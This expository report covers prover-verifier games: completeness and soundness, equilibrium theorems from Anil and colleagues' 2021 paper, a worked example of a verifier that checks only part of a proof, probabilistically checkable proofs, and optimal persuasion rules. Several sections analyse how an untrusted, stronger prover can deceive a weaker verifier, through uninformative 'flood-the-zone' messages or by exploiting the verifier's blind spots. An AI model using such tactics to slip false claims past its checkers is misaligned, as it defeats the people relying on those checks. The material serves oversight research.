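# How strong a verifier must be for honesty to be the equilibrium of a prover-verifier game

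## The prover, the verifier and what an honest equilibrium is

A prover-verifier game has two players of unequal strength. The prover, who is untrusted and usually the stronger player, sends a message supporting an answer. The verifier, who is weaker but trusted, reads the message and accepts or rejects. The idea comes from complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources needed to solve them. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted these games as a way to get checkable answers from systems more capable than the people or programs supervising them.

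Logical formulas are the standard example. In (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), each letter stands for true or false. Finding values that make the whole formula true takes only a short search with three letters. A formula with 300 letters has 2^300 candidate assignments, a number of 91 digits, and every known method needs an enormous search in the worst case. Checking a candidate is quick and doesn't require trusting whoever supplied it. If a and c are true and b is false, one pass through the formula shows that every bracket is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, describe the obvious proof system for such formulas. The prover hands over a satisfying assignment, and the verifier checks it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

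*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this arrangement into a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. Their interests therefore align when the claim is true and conflict when it is false. Whether play settles on honest proof, as the designer hopes, depends a great deal on what the verifier can check.

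### Completeness and soundness

Goldwasser and colleagues require that a proof procedure make it possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and easy to check a proof, however long it took to find. Completeness formalizes the first requirement, and soundness formalizes the second.

The verifier takes a claim x and a message m and returns a verdict v(x, m), which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A prover p is a rule that picks a message p(x) for each claim x.

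- **Completeness:** there is a prover p such that v(x, p(x)) = 1 for every true claim x.
- **Soundness:** for every prover p and every false claim x, v(x, p(x)) = 0.

In the example, the claim is that a given formula has a satisfying assignment. The checker is complete because a prover can always get a true claim accepted by sending a satisfying assignment. It is sound because no prover can send anything that passes if the formula is unsatisfiable.

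Completeness needs only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every prover. Neither property is useful alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Anil and colleagues describe the two properties in terms of recall and precision. Completeness makes perfect recall possible, because the verifier accepts every true claim when given the right proofs. Soundness guarantees perfect precision, because the verifier accepts only true claims, whatever proofs it receives. The prover doesn't have to show that a false claim is false, since the verifier rejects any claim that arrives without an acceptable proof.

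Real verifiers make mistakes, so a usable definition must allow for error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses two error rates, ε_c and ε_s. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c when facing the intended prover, and reject a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever the prover does. The proof system is valid if ε_c + ε_s < 1.

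The bound is 1 because a verifier can reach that sum without reading anything. If it accepts every claim with probability q, its completeness error is 1 − q and its soundness error is q, which add up to 1. A sum below 1 means that the verifier accepts a properly supported true claim more often than any prover can get it to accept a false one. This condition is easy to meet. A verifier that accepts every good proof meets it even if a deceitful prover can fool it six times in ten, since its errors add up to 0.6.

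Repeating a test can make it harder for a dishonest prover to pass. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give the example of Marla, who claims that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each drink into an unmarked cup, choosing at random which goes on the left, and then asks her which is which. If Marla cannot tell them apart, she will still get a single round right half the time, but her chance of getting fifty rounds right is 2^−50, or about one in a thousand trillion. This works because Arthur makes a new random choice in every round. Repetition does not help a verifier with a fixed blind spot, since a message that deceives it once will deceive it again. Neural networks may well have such blind spots, so one cannot assume that asking a learned verifier many times will reduce its error.

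### What the verifier can do

Complexity theorists define classes of problems by the powers they grant the verifier. NP, which includes satisfiability, is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a written proof that a verifier without randomness can check in polynomial time. Arora and Barak show that letting this verifier question the prover does not enlarge the class. Because the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript is then an ordinary written proof.

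A verifier that tosses secret coins can check some claims that have no known short written proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks questions that depend on random choices the prover cannot see, and it must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Suppose the claim is that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renumbering of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for every such pair. The verifier can instead pick one of the two networks in secret, scramble its numbering and ask the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same network with different numbering, the prover can only guess. Interactive proofs can also establish that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and they cover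 the whole class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the soundness error, the chance of accepting a false claim, must be exactly zero, the class shrinks to NP. The prover has unlimited computing power in both cases, so the difference comes from the verifier's coins and its tolerance for a small error.

The verifier class is the set of decision rules that a particular verifier can carry out. Three kinds of limit restrict this set, and they are worth distinguishing because relaxing one may leave the others in place.

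A verifier's architecture limits which rules it can represent. For example, a verifier that compares a weighted sum of message bits with a threshold cannot check whether two bits agree, however long it trains. Anil and colleagues suggest constraining a neural verifier through its architecture, size and depth. Their formal example of a verifier class is the set of functions that Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) can compute within some maximum size.

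Limited computing time can rule out a verification rule that is easy to write down. "Try every assignment and accept if one works" fits in a few lines of code, but for a formula with 300 variables it would never finish in practice. The classical verifier of complexity theory has this kind of limit because it must stop after a polynomial number of steps.

A verifier may be unable to read all of the input or all of the proof. In one of Anil and colleagues' experiments, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 image, but was designed to process only part of the image. It relied on the prover to tell it where to look, though it was free to ignore the advice. Thaler (2022) notes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that a mathematician could become highly confident in a theorem after looking at only a few symbols of a purported proof, if the proof is written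 in a specific and mildly redundant format. Reading only part of an ordinary proof doesn't give the same assurance, because the reader may have skipped the one line that is wrong.

### Sound against which provers?

A definition of soundness covers every prover in a particular class. For interactive proofs, that class includes provers using any possible strategy. Cryptographers often use a weaker notion, called an argument. Thaler explains that an argument system allows "proofs" of false statements to exist, as long as finding one would take an enormous amount of computing power.

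His password example shows how this works. Alice picks a random password and publishes a scrambled version of it, using a function that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. To convince Bob later that she published the scrambled text, she gives him a password that produces it. Bob's check is sound only against people who lack the computing power to reverse the function, even though he applies the same rule to everyone.

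Goldreich's monograph *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* treats this weaker guarantee as a fundamentally different notion of proof. In its standard version, soundness holds only against provers that polynomial-size circuits can implement. These systems, called arguments, may need less communication than interactive proofs. But running many copies in parallel, which reliably reduces the soundness error of an interactive proof, sometimes fails to do so for an argument.

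A larger prover class can only make completeness easier, because it offers more candidates for the one good prover, and can only make soundness harder. A verifier that is sound against weak provers may therefore not be sound against stronger ones. This is a common risk in machine learning, where a verifier normally trains against one particular prover. High accuracy against that prover may mean only that the verifier has learned to detect a "tell", an accidental feature of the messages that correlates with false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore freeze the trained verifier and strengthen the attack on it, either by training the prover further or by optimizing the messages directly. They concede that a verifier can pass both tests even though convincing false proofs exist that the search did not find. The tests give evidence of soundness against provers that can be built and run, which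 is weaker than the mathematical property.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Completeness and soundness are properties of a verifier, while an equilibrium describes the strategies the two players settle on when each pursues its own reward. Suppose half of all formulas are satisfiable and the verifier cannot tell which without help. The verifier earns a point for each correct verdict, and the prover earns a point for each acceptance.

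A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. *Example: the prover sends a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, and the verifier accepts exactly the assignments that check out. The verifier is right every time, and the prover has no message that would win acceptance for an unsatisfiable formula.*

In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits to a rule first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can. If r(v) is the prover's best reply to the rule v, the verifier chooses the v that does best when paired with r(v). Should the prover have several equally good replies, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the verifier prepares for the one that hurts it most. *Example: announcing "I reject everything" would make the verifier right half the time, and announcing "I accept whatever checks out" makes it right every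 time, because the prover's best reply is then to send real solutions. The verifier announces the check.*

The order of play matters because the same game has a much worse Nash equilibrium, in which the prover sends blank messages and the verifier rejects everything. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, since the verifier would ignore real proofs and blank messages give it nothing to check. Both would do better if the prover sent real proofs and the verifier checked them. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem. A verifier that moves first can solve it by announcing its check.

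In an honest equilibrium, the prover proves true claims and the verifier accepts them, while the verifier rejects false claims. An equilibrium in which the prover sends blank messages and the verifier rejects everything is not honest, because the verifier ignores the prover. An equilibrium can also fail to be honest because the prover deceives the verifier. Suppose the verifier can read only the first half of the brackets in each formula, and for 40 percent of the unsatisfiable formulas some assignment makes that half true. The prover sends those assignments, and the verifier accepts them. By checking what it can read, the verifier is still right about 80 percent of all formulas, compared with 50 percent if it ignored the prover, so it has good reason to keep checking. If its class contains no better rule, the outcome is stable, and the prover keeps getting false claims accepted.

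Moving first does not help this verifier, because it has no better rule to announce. Realizability is the assumption that the verifier class contains a verifier that is both complete and sound. Anil and colleagues' equilibrium theorem relies on this assumption, and the cases that follow test it.

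## The 2021 equilibrium theorem and its assumption about the verifier

Anil and colleagues asked which versions of the game have honest proof as their equilibrium. Their main positive result, Theorem 2, covers games in which the verifier commits to a rule before anyone learns the claim. In those games, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when it forms a complete and sound proof system. One step of the short proof depends on what the verifier class contains.

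### The two losses and the decision problem

Each claim x has a true label f(x), which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The prover reads x and sends a message m. The verifier's output v(x, m) is now the probability it assigns to "yes". Each player tries to minimize its average loss over a fixed distribution of claims.

- **Verifier's loss:** −log v(x, m) if the claim is true, and −log(1 − v(x, m)) if it is false.
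- **Prover's loss:** −log v(x, m), whether the claim is true or false.

The quantity −log q is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. The verifier's loss is therefore zero if it is certain and right, and infinite if it is certain and wrong. The label doesn't appear in the prover's loss, because the prover always argues for "yes".

In what Anil and colleagues call the abstract decision problem, the prover chooses from a set P of functions that map claims to messages. The verifier has a set V of base rules, each of which answers 0 (reject) or 1 (accept), and it can mix them. For example, putting weight 0.7 on a rule that accepts and 0.3 on a rule that rejects gives an output of 0.7. Both sets contain every constant function, so the prover can always send the same message and the verifier can always give the same answer.

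The definition then adds realizability, the assumption that V contains a rule v* that is complete and sound for the provers in P. The theorems rely on this assumption without restating it because it is part of the problem's definition. It is stricter than it looks because P contains every constant function. Any message can therefore accompany any claim, so v* must reject every possible message for every false claim.

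The assumption is harmless for satisfiability, since v* checks a proposed assignment in one pass. Anil and colleagues argue that for problems with large search spaces, it is easy to find a verifier architecture that can check proofs but cannot solve the problem. They also suggest applying the game to problems for which nobody yet knows a verification protocol, where the existence of v* would be a conjecture.

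### Eight orders of play

The prover and verifier can choose their strategies simultaneously, or either can choose first. They can learn the instance, meaning the particular claim and its label, before, between or after these choices. These orderings give eight games, which Anil and colleagues sort as follows.

| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
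|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
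| Instance, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears in every game where the verifier learns the instance before choosing its rule. For any single claim, either "always yes" or "always no" is correct, and V contains both. The verifier picks the correct one and reaches zero loss without using a proof.

Flood-the-zone is named after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true. Anil and colleagues demonstrate it with a toy problem called the binary erasure channel. The input is a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the claim is that the bit is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover may send "1" only when the bit is 1 and "0" only when the bit is 0, but it may send "2", an erasure, in either case.

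Suppose the prover moves first. If it commits to naming the bit, the verifier believes it and assigns probability 0 to "yes" whenever the bit is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If it instead commits to always sending "2", an erasure that tells the verifier nothing about the bit, the verifier's best answer is 1/2, and the prover's loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. The prover therefore chooses to send erasures.

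The same reasoning applies beyond this toy example. A verifier that knows the prover's strategy and can compute the odds answers each message with the probability that the claim is true given that message. These probabilities average to the overall share of true claims, whatever strategy the prover uses. Since −log is convex, the prover's average loss is smallest when every message leads to the same probability, which happens when the messages carry no information about whether the claim is true.

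A prover with a different payoff would send different messages, but moving first still wouldn't make it honest. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a standard example from economics in which a prosecutor commits to a method of investigation before a judge decides. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. An accurate investigation would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that reports "convict" for all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. A defendant with a "convict" report is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge, reasoning correctly, convicts 60 percent of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

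### The proof of Theorem 2

The simplest case is the game in which the verifier commits to a rule, the players learn the claim, and the prover then chooses a message. We assume every claim has a positive probability of coming up.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the verifier uses a complete and sound rule and the prover sends the proofs that this rule accepts. The verifier's loss is then zero, the minimum. The prover already gets every true claim accepted, and no message would get a false one accepted. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

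The other direction starts from an equilibrium and shows that the verifier's rule must be complete and sound.

1. The verifier's loss is never negative. It is zero only if the verifier is certain and right about every claim, given how the prover replies.
2. Suppose the verifier announces v*. On a true claim, some message brings the prover's loss down to zero, so the prover sends such a message. On a false claim, every message fails. The verifier is then certain and right every time, and its loss is zero. **This line uses realizability, because the verifier can announce v* only if its class contains v\*.**
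3. It follows that no rule with a loss above zero can be the verifier's equilibrium choice, since switching to v* would be better.
4. Suppose the verifier's rule is not sound. Then for some false claim there is a message that gets a probability above zero. The prover sends that message or a more convincing one, and the verifier's loss on that claim is positive. Step 3 rules this out.
5. Suppose the rule is not complete. Then for some true claim no message gets probability 1. The verifier's loss on that claim is positive, and step 3 rules this out too.

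The argument still holds when the verifier can mix rules, because the verifier can put all its weight on v*. If it instead mixed evenly between two complete and sound rules that required proofs in different formats, it would accept each proof with probability only 1/2.

The game in which the prover must fix its whole strategy before learning the claim needs more careful treatment than it receives in the published proof. Once the verifier has announced v*, the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does, because v* assigns probability 0 to "yes" on every false claim. The prover's loss is therefore the same whether it sends blanks or proofs on true claims, and whether v* gives the verifier zero loss depends on how the prover breaks this tie. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a weak one, in which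 it breaks them against the leader. The theorem holds under the strong convention.

Under the weak convention, the verifier can adjust v* by outputting a small probability ε wherever v* would output 0. All losses are then finite, and the prover strictly gains by proving true claims. The verifier's loss is at most −log(1 − ε), which approaches zero as ε shrinks. This repair also requires v*, since the adjusted rule is a mixture of v* and "always yes".

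### What happens when the class does not contain v*

If V lacks a complete and sound rule, the verifier has no such rule to announce in step 2. It still chooses the available rule with the smallest loss, which may be unsound. That loss is above zero, and steps 4 and 5 no longer produce a contradiction.

The erasure channel shows this if the verifier can tell "0" from the other messages but cannot tell "1" from "2". The prover sends "1" when the bit is 1 and "2" when the bit is 0, and the verifier sees the same thing both times. The message that would settle the matter still exists, but this verifier cannot recognize it. Its best rule is to answer 1/2, for an average loss of 0.69. Announcing 0.6 or 0.4 instead would raise the loss to 0.71. Moving first does not help the verifier, and in equilibrium the prover gets false claims rated exactly as likely as true ones.

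The theorem does not carry over, even approximately, to a verifier class that only nearly contains v*. Suppose the best available rule leaves an average loss of 0.01 once the prover has replied. That whole loss could come from false claims that make up 0.5 percent of the inputs, with a loss of 2 on each, which corresponds to the verifier giving a false claim a probability of 0.86 of being true. The average loss can therefore be low while the prover reliably wins on a small set of claims, but soundness is a condition on every claim. Hammond and Adam-Day later constructed a game with an error-prone but valid verifier in which the correspondence between equilibria and proof systems fails in both directions.

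Later theorems of this type keep the same step. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for language models with looser conditions on the losses. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves another for a game in which one model solves a problem and a second rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. Its proof states the step explicitly, arguing that a verifier with zero loss exists because a perfect classifier would be one. This is a stronger assumption than the existence of v*, because a perfect classifier can tell whether any solution is correct, however badly written, while v* need only recognize good proofs and reject everything offered for a wrong answer. Training a small language model to act as the verifier does not guarantee that it can do either.

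### Why v* is not enough when both players move at once

Theorem 3 concerns the game in which both players choose simultaneously and then learn the claim. A complete and sound protocol is still a Nash equilibrium of this game, by the same argument as before, but some Nash equilibria are not complete and sound protocols, even though V contains v*.

The reason is that in step 2 the prover responded to the announcement of v* by sending proofs. A Nash equilibrium allows no such response, because each player's switch is judged with the other's strategy held fixed. Blank messages and a verifier that ignores them therefore form an equilibrium here too. With these losses and half the claims true, that verifier assigns every claim a probability of 1/2. If only the verifier switched to v*, its loss would rise from 0.69 to infinity, because v* rejects the blank messages that accompany true claims.

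Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) study games in which an informed sender can say anything to an uninformed receiver without penalty. They note that these games always have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals no information. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given game has an equilibrium that gives the receiver more than it could get by ignoring the sender.

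A prover-verifier game reduces to cheap talk when the verifier cannot check anything. If one message raised the verifier's estimate more than the others did, the prover would send it for every claim, true or false, and it would stop carrying information. So the verifier keeps its initial estimate in every equilibrium. Adding v* to the class makes an honest equilibrium possible, but the uninformative equilibrium still exists.

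For training, this means that a verifier can end up ignoring the prover even when the optimization works correctly. Garrido-Merchán argues that, in learned communication generally, a run that ends with an unused channel has converged to the wrong equilibrium, so training needs a way to steer towards the right one rather than a better optimizer. Anil and colleagues did this in two ways. In one of their experiments, they updated the verifier several times for each update of the prover. They also sometimes trained the prover to solve the problem beforehand, so that its early messages would correlate with the answers and be useful to the verifier.

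In the erasure channel, simultaneous training by gradient descent provably finds the honest protocol. Let a be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. A verifier that has adapted to the prover's current strategy treats an erasure as "yes" with probability (1 − a)/(2 − a − b). If a and b both start at 0.5, this is 0.5. When the bit is 0, an erasure is more likely than "0" to get a "yes", so b falls. When the bit is 1, the message "1" is more likely than an erasure to get a "yes", so a rises. When a reaches 0.9 and b reaches 0.1, an erasure counts as "yes" with probability only 0.1, which gives the prover even more reason to send "1" whenever it can. Eventually only false claims arrive with erasures, and the verifier rejects them.

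Theorem 4 requires every message to start with positive probability, which excludes a prover that begins by sending only erasures. The proof also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and it adds a small penalty that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. If the prover leads and takes the verifier's reaction into account, the gradients reverse, and the prover converges to sending only erasures. For the verifier-leading games, which have the best equilibria, Anil and colleagues showed only that training converges when it starts close enough to the solution.

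### Two experiments and a stress test

Training a verifier as the leader requires computing how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier, which often takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues therefore trained the two networks by alternating updates and looked for Nash equilibria. Given v*, every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so this search can find one. But it can also find Nash equilibria that are not verifier-leading, so they needed a test to tell them apart.

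For this they used the two attacks on a frozen verifier described earlier. The first, training the prover further, corresponds to the game where the prover commits to a strategy before learning the claim. The second, optimizing a message directly, starting from the one the prover sent for a particular input, corresponds to the game where the prover already knows the claim. As a collaborative baseline, they trained a second pair of networks, rewarding the prover for helping the verifier reach the correct answer.

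The erasure channel experiment used 16 messages, small networks and equal numbers of zeros and ones. The verifier settled on the desired protocol after roughly 400 training iterations. Under both attacks it scored 1.0 on recall and 1.0 on precision, while the collaboratively trained verifier scored 1.0 on recall and 0.0 on precision. That last pair of numbers cannot be right as labelled, because when half the inputs are true, a verifier that accepts all of them has a precision of at least 0.5. The captions use the term specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits the 0.0 and means that the collaborative verifier rejected no false claims. It had trained with a prover that had no incentive to deceive it, so it learned to rely on the prover's messages, and a hostile prover could fool it every time.

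The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because training continued until the frozen verifier reached it. The channel also made the verifier's task unusually easy by preventing the prover from sending "1" when the bit was 0. The verifier only had to learn which message could not be faked. In the abstract decision problem, the prover can send any message, and the verifier must detect false ones itself.

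FindThePlus, the plus-sign task described earlier, comes closer to that. The plus covers a 3-by-3 patch of the 10-by-10 image, and its colour, red or blue, determines the label. The prover, a convolutional network, receives the whole image and sends the verifier a list of 32 numbers. The verifier uses these numbers to aim four zoomed-in views at parts of the image, then computes its answer from those views with a linear classifier. The prover can direct the verifier to the wrong part of the image, but it cannot change what is there.

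The trained prover sent the location of the plus when the plus had the colour the prover was arguing for. When it didn't, the prover pointed to the patch that looked most like such a plus, and the verifier usually rejected it. Against a prover with further training, the frozen verifier scored 1.0 on both measures. Against directly optimized messages, its recall was still 1.0 and its precision (again, apparently specificity) was 0.99. The collaborative baseline scored 0.0 under both attacks.

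On that reading, the search found a message that fooled the verifier for about one in a hundred false images, so even this verifier was not sound in the theorem's sense. The figure is also favourable, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training and Anil and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best against optimized messages, from the best of four runs.

Either attack can prove a verifier unsound, but failing to find a false proof doesn't prove it sound. Because both attacks follow gradients from a starting point, they may miss a false proof that lies far from anything the prover has sent. This risk grows with the space of possible messages. An exhaustive search could determine whether a verifier is sound for 16 possible messages, but not for lists of 32 real numbers, let alone paragraphs of text.

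These 2021 results are for toy problems that a person can solve at a glance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that machine-learning researchers have since used prover-verifier games mainly in training, to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. In both of the original tasks, a good checking rule was easy to describe in advance. In one, the verifier could accept the message that cannot be forged, and in the other it could check for the plus where the prover points. Anil and colleagues did not weaken the verifier until no such rule remained, so their experiments did not test the case without v*.

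## A worked example: a verifier that can check only part of a proof

Theorem 2 does not apply when the verifier has no complete and sound rule to announce, but we can work out the equilibrium by hand if the game is small enough. The game below is an invented example.

A claim is true with probability p. Every true claim has a correct proof of ten steps. Any ten-step proof of a false claim contains at least one false step, and the prover decides where to put it. The verifier recognizes any false step it checks, but it can check only three steps. It commits to a rule first and tries to make as few errors as possible, counting accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one equally. The prover wants its proof accepted.

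A verifier that could check all ten steps would be complete and sound. A verifier that can check only three is sound only if it rejects every proof, so it cannot also be complete, and realizability fails. How much worse this verifier performs depends on how it picks the three steps and on the format of the proof.

### The same three steps every time

Suppose the verifier always checks steps 1, 2 and 3. The prover knows this and puts the flaw in step 7. Every proof then passes, so passing is no evidence that a proof is correct, and the verifier can base its decision only on p. Its error rate is 1 − p if it accepts every proof and p if it rejects every proof.

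At p = 0.7 the verifier accepts everything. Its error is 0.3, and the prover gets every false claim accepted. At p = 0.3 the verifier rejects everything. Its error is again 0.3, but now every error is the rejection of a true claim with a correct proof. Neither player can do better in either case.

The result is much the same if the verifier reports a probability and is scored by the log loss that Anil and colleagues used. At p = 0.7, it reports 0.7 for every claim, and its average loss is 0.61 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), the same as it would be with no prover.

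### Three steps drawn at random

Now suppose the verifier picks its three steps at random after the prover has sent the proof. Each step has a 3 in 10 chance of being checked, so a single flaw goes undetected with probability 0.7. The prover includes only one flaw, since a second would make detection more likely. The verifier can't do better by favouring some steps, because the ten checking probabilities add up to 3. At least one of them is therefore 0.3 or less, and the prover would put the flaw in that step.

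If the verifier accepts every proof that passes, it errs only on false claims whose flaw it misses, so its error rate is 0.7(1 − p). At p = 0.7 this is 0.21, lower than the 0.3 from accepting every claim, although the prover still gets 70 percent of false claims accepted. At p = 0.3 the error rate is 0.49, and rejecting everything is better. Accepting every proof that passes and rejecting everything have equal error rates when 0.7(1 − p) = p, which gives a p of about 0.41.

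Below that point, a claim whose proof passes is still more likely to be false than true. At p = 0.3, passing raises the probability that the claim is true only from 0.30 to 0.38. The verifier therefore does best to ignore its check, even though the check never fails a correct proof. This verifier is valid by Hammond and Adam-Day's definition, but the definition doesn't account for how common false claims are, so a valid verifier can be useless when enough claims are false.

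A verifier that checks k random steps misses a single flaw with probability 1 − k/10, so each extra check lowers that probability by only 0.1. At p = 0.3, the verifier must check at least six steps to do better than rejecting everything.

### A format that spreads the error

Suppose instead that the proof format forces at least half the steps of any false proof to be false. Three random checks then all land on correct steps with probability at most 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12. Accepting the proofs that pass is now the best rule at both values of p.

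| Steps checked | Chance of missing a false proof | Best rule and error at p = 0.7 | Best rule and error at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three, ordinary format | 1 | Accept everything: 0.30 | Reject everything: 0.30 |
| Random three, ordinary format | 0.7 | Accept if it passes: 0.21 | Reject everything: 0.30 |
| Random three, half the steps false | 1/12 | Accept if it passes: 0.025 | Accept if it passes: 0.058 |

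In the ordinary format, a verifier that checks nine of the ten steps at random would still miss a single flaw one time in ten, so it would have to check all ten to do better than three checks in the new format.

A verifier that checks three steps must still choose them at random in the new format. If it always checked the same three, the prover could put all five false steps among the other seven. A verifier that checked six steps would catch every false proof, even if it always checked the same six, because the other four couldn't contain all five false steps. A complete and sound rule therefore requires ten checks in the ordinary format and six in the new one. Realizability depends on how the prover must write the proof as well as on the verifier's capacity.

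### Probabilistically checkable proofs

*Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (Sudan, 2009) surveys proof formats that spread errors in this way. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, lets a verifier detect a false proof by reading a few randomly chosen bits.

The logical formulas from the start of the report show what the format has to achieve. Suppose each bracket contains three letters and the prover has written down an assignment. The verifier could pick one bracket at random and look up the values of its three letters, reading only three bits of the proof. But some unsatisfiable formulas have an assignment that makes all but one bracket true. With 1,000 brackets, each check would have a one in a thousand chance of finding the false bracket, so the verifier would need about a thousand checks to have a good chance of finding it.

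The PCP theorem removes this dependence on length by giving a proof format and a verifier that reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim and rejects any purported proof of a false claim with at least some fixed probability. Sudan reports that Johan Håstad later reduced the number of bits to three, with an almost one-half chance of catching a false claim. Twenty independent rounds of that test would read 60 bits and let a false claim through about one time in a million.

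Moshkovitz dates the first proof of the theorem to 1992 in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* and explains why an error spreads through a proof written in the new format. Many statements can each imply the same one, so if no valid reasoning leads to the conclusion, almost all of the implications fail.

The construction she outlines relies on error-correcting codes, which rewrite texts so that any two different texts differ in most places. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so if we list their heights at the same thousand points, the lists differ in at least 999 places. The PCP construction uses polynomials in many variables, which have a similar property. It rewrites the original proof as a table of a polynomial's values and adds partial sums, which let the verifier check a very long sum by looking at a few entries.

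The word "forces" in the ten-step example is a simplification, because a real prover can ignore the format and write whatever it likes. The verifier therefore also has to test whether the table is close to a polynomial, which it does by reading values along a random line. The prover must also commit to the whole text beforehand, for example by writing it down, as Moshkovitz points out. A prover that could make up each entry after seeing the question would be in the same position as one that knew which three steps the verifier would check.

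The verifier needs randomness here too. Sudan notes that if a verifier read a fixed number of bits and tossed no coins, a short brute-force search over the possible values of those bits would find a proof it accepts. Such a verifier would learn nothing from the prover that it couldn't have worked out alone.

The prover has to write a longer proof so that the verifier can read less. Sudan's "optimistic estimate" of the proof length in Håstad's construction is about n^106, where n is the length of the ordinary proof. By 2009 other constructions had reduced this to n times a power of log n, though their verifiers had to read more bits.

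A PCP reduces only how much of the proof the verifier must read; the verifier must still read the claim and compute for a polynomial number of steps. The theorem also assumes a system of logic in which a program can already check complete proofs. An argument in ordinary prose comes with no such program, and having more false steps to find doesn't help a verifier that can't recognize them.

### A listener who can check one fact

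Most evidence in everyday life comes in a format the verifier didn't design. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask how well a listener can do when the facts are fixed and it can check only some of them. A speaker, who corresponds to the prover, knows the values of several "aspects" of a situation and wants the listener to accept a request. The listener wants to accept only if the values justify it, but can check at most one aspect. To minimize the probability of a mistake, it commits to a rule that determines, for each message from the speaker, which aspect to check and when to accept.

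One of their illustrations is a job applicant with two previous employers, where the new employer has time to interview only one of them. Their first numerical example fits this story. The applicant's two scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer should hire if they add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant can do no better than to check the first score and hire if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong decision 1/4 of the time. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose which score to show, and hires anyone who shows a score of at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 1/6.

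Even the best rule misjudges 1/6 of applicants. An applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.6 deserves the job and doesn't get it, while an undeserving applicant with 0.7 and 0.1 is hired by showing the 0.7. Two thirds of the mistakes consist of hiring someone undeserving, and about 22 percent of undeserving applicants get the job.

The proof that 1/6 is the minimum rests on what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Take three applicants: one who did well in both jobs and deserves to be hired, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. Rejecting the deserving applicant is a mistake. If the employer instead checks the first job and hires, the applicant who did well only in that job can say what the deserving applicant says and be hired too. If the employer checks the second job and hires, the applicant who did well only in the second can do the same. Every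 response leads to a mistake about at least one of the three, so the probabilities of a mistake about each must add up to at least 1. In the numerical example, Glazer and Rubinstein divide part of the square of possible scores into such triples, and the unavoidable mistakes add up to 1/6.

The argument allows for random checks, which help in some problems but not in the hiring example. If the applicant reports both scores and the employer verifies one at random, an undeserving applicant can lie about one score and get away with it half the time, which brings the error back up to 1/4. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a rule without randomness is optimal whenever the scores have this uniform distribution, higher scores always count in the applicant's favour, and the set of cases to reject is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points).

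Random checks help when one aspect means little without the other. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. With three equally likely versions of events for each witness, the best rule without randomness is wrong 2/9 of the time. Asking the lawyer what both witnesses said and then tossing a coin to choose which one to check reduces this to 1/6. For any finite problem with two aspects, Glazer and Rubinstein show that some optimal rule uses at most one fair coin toss to decide between rejecting the request and checking one aspect or the other.

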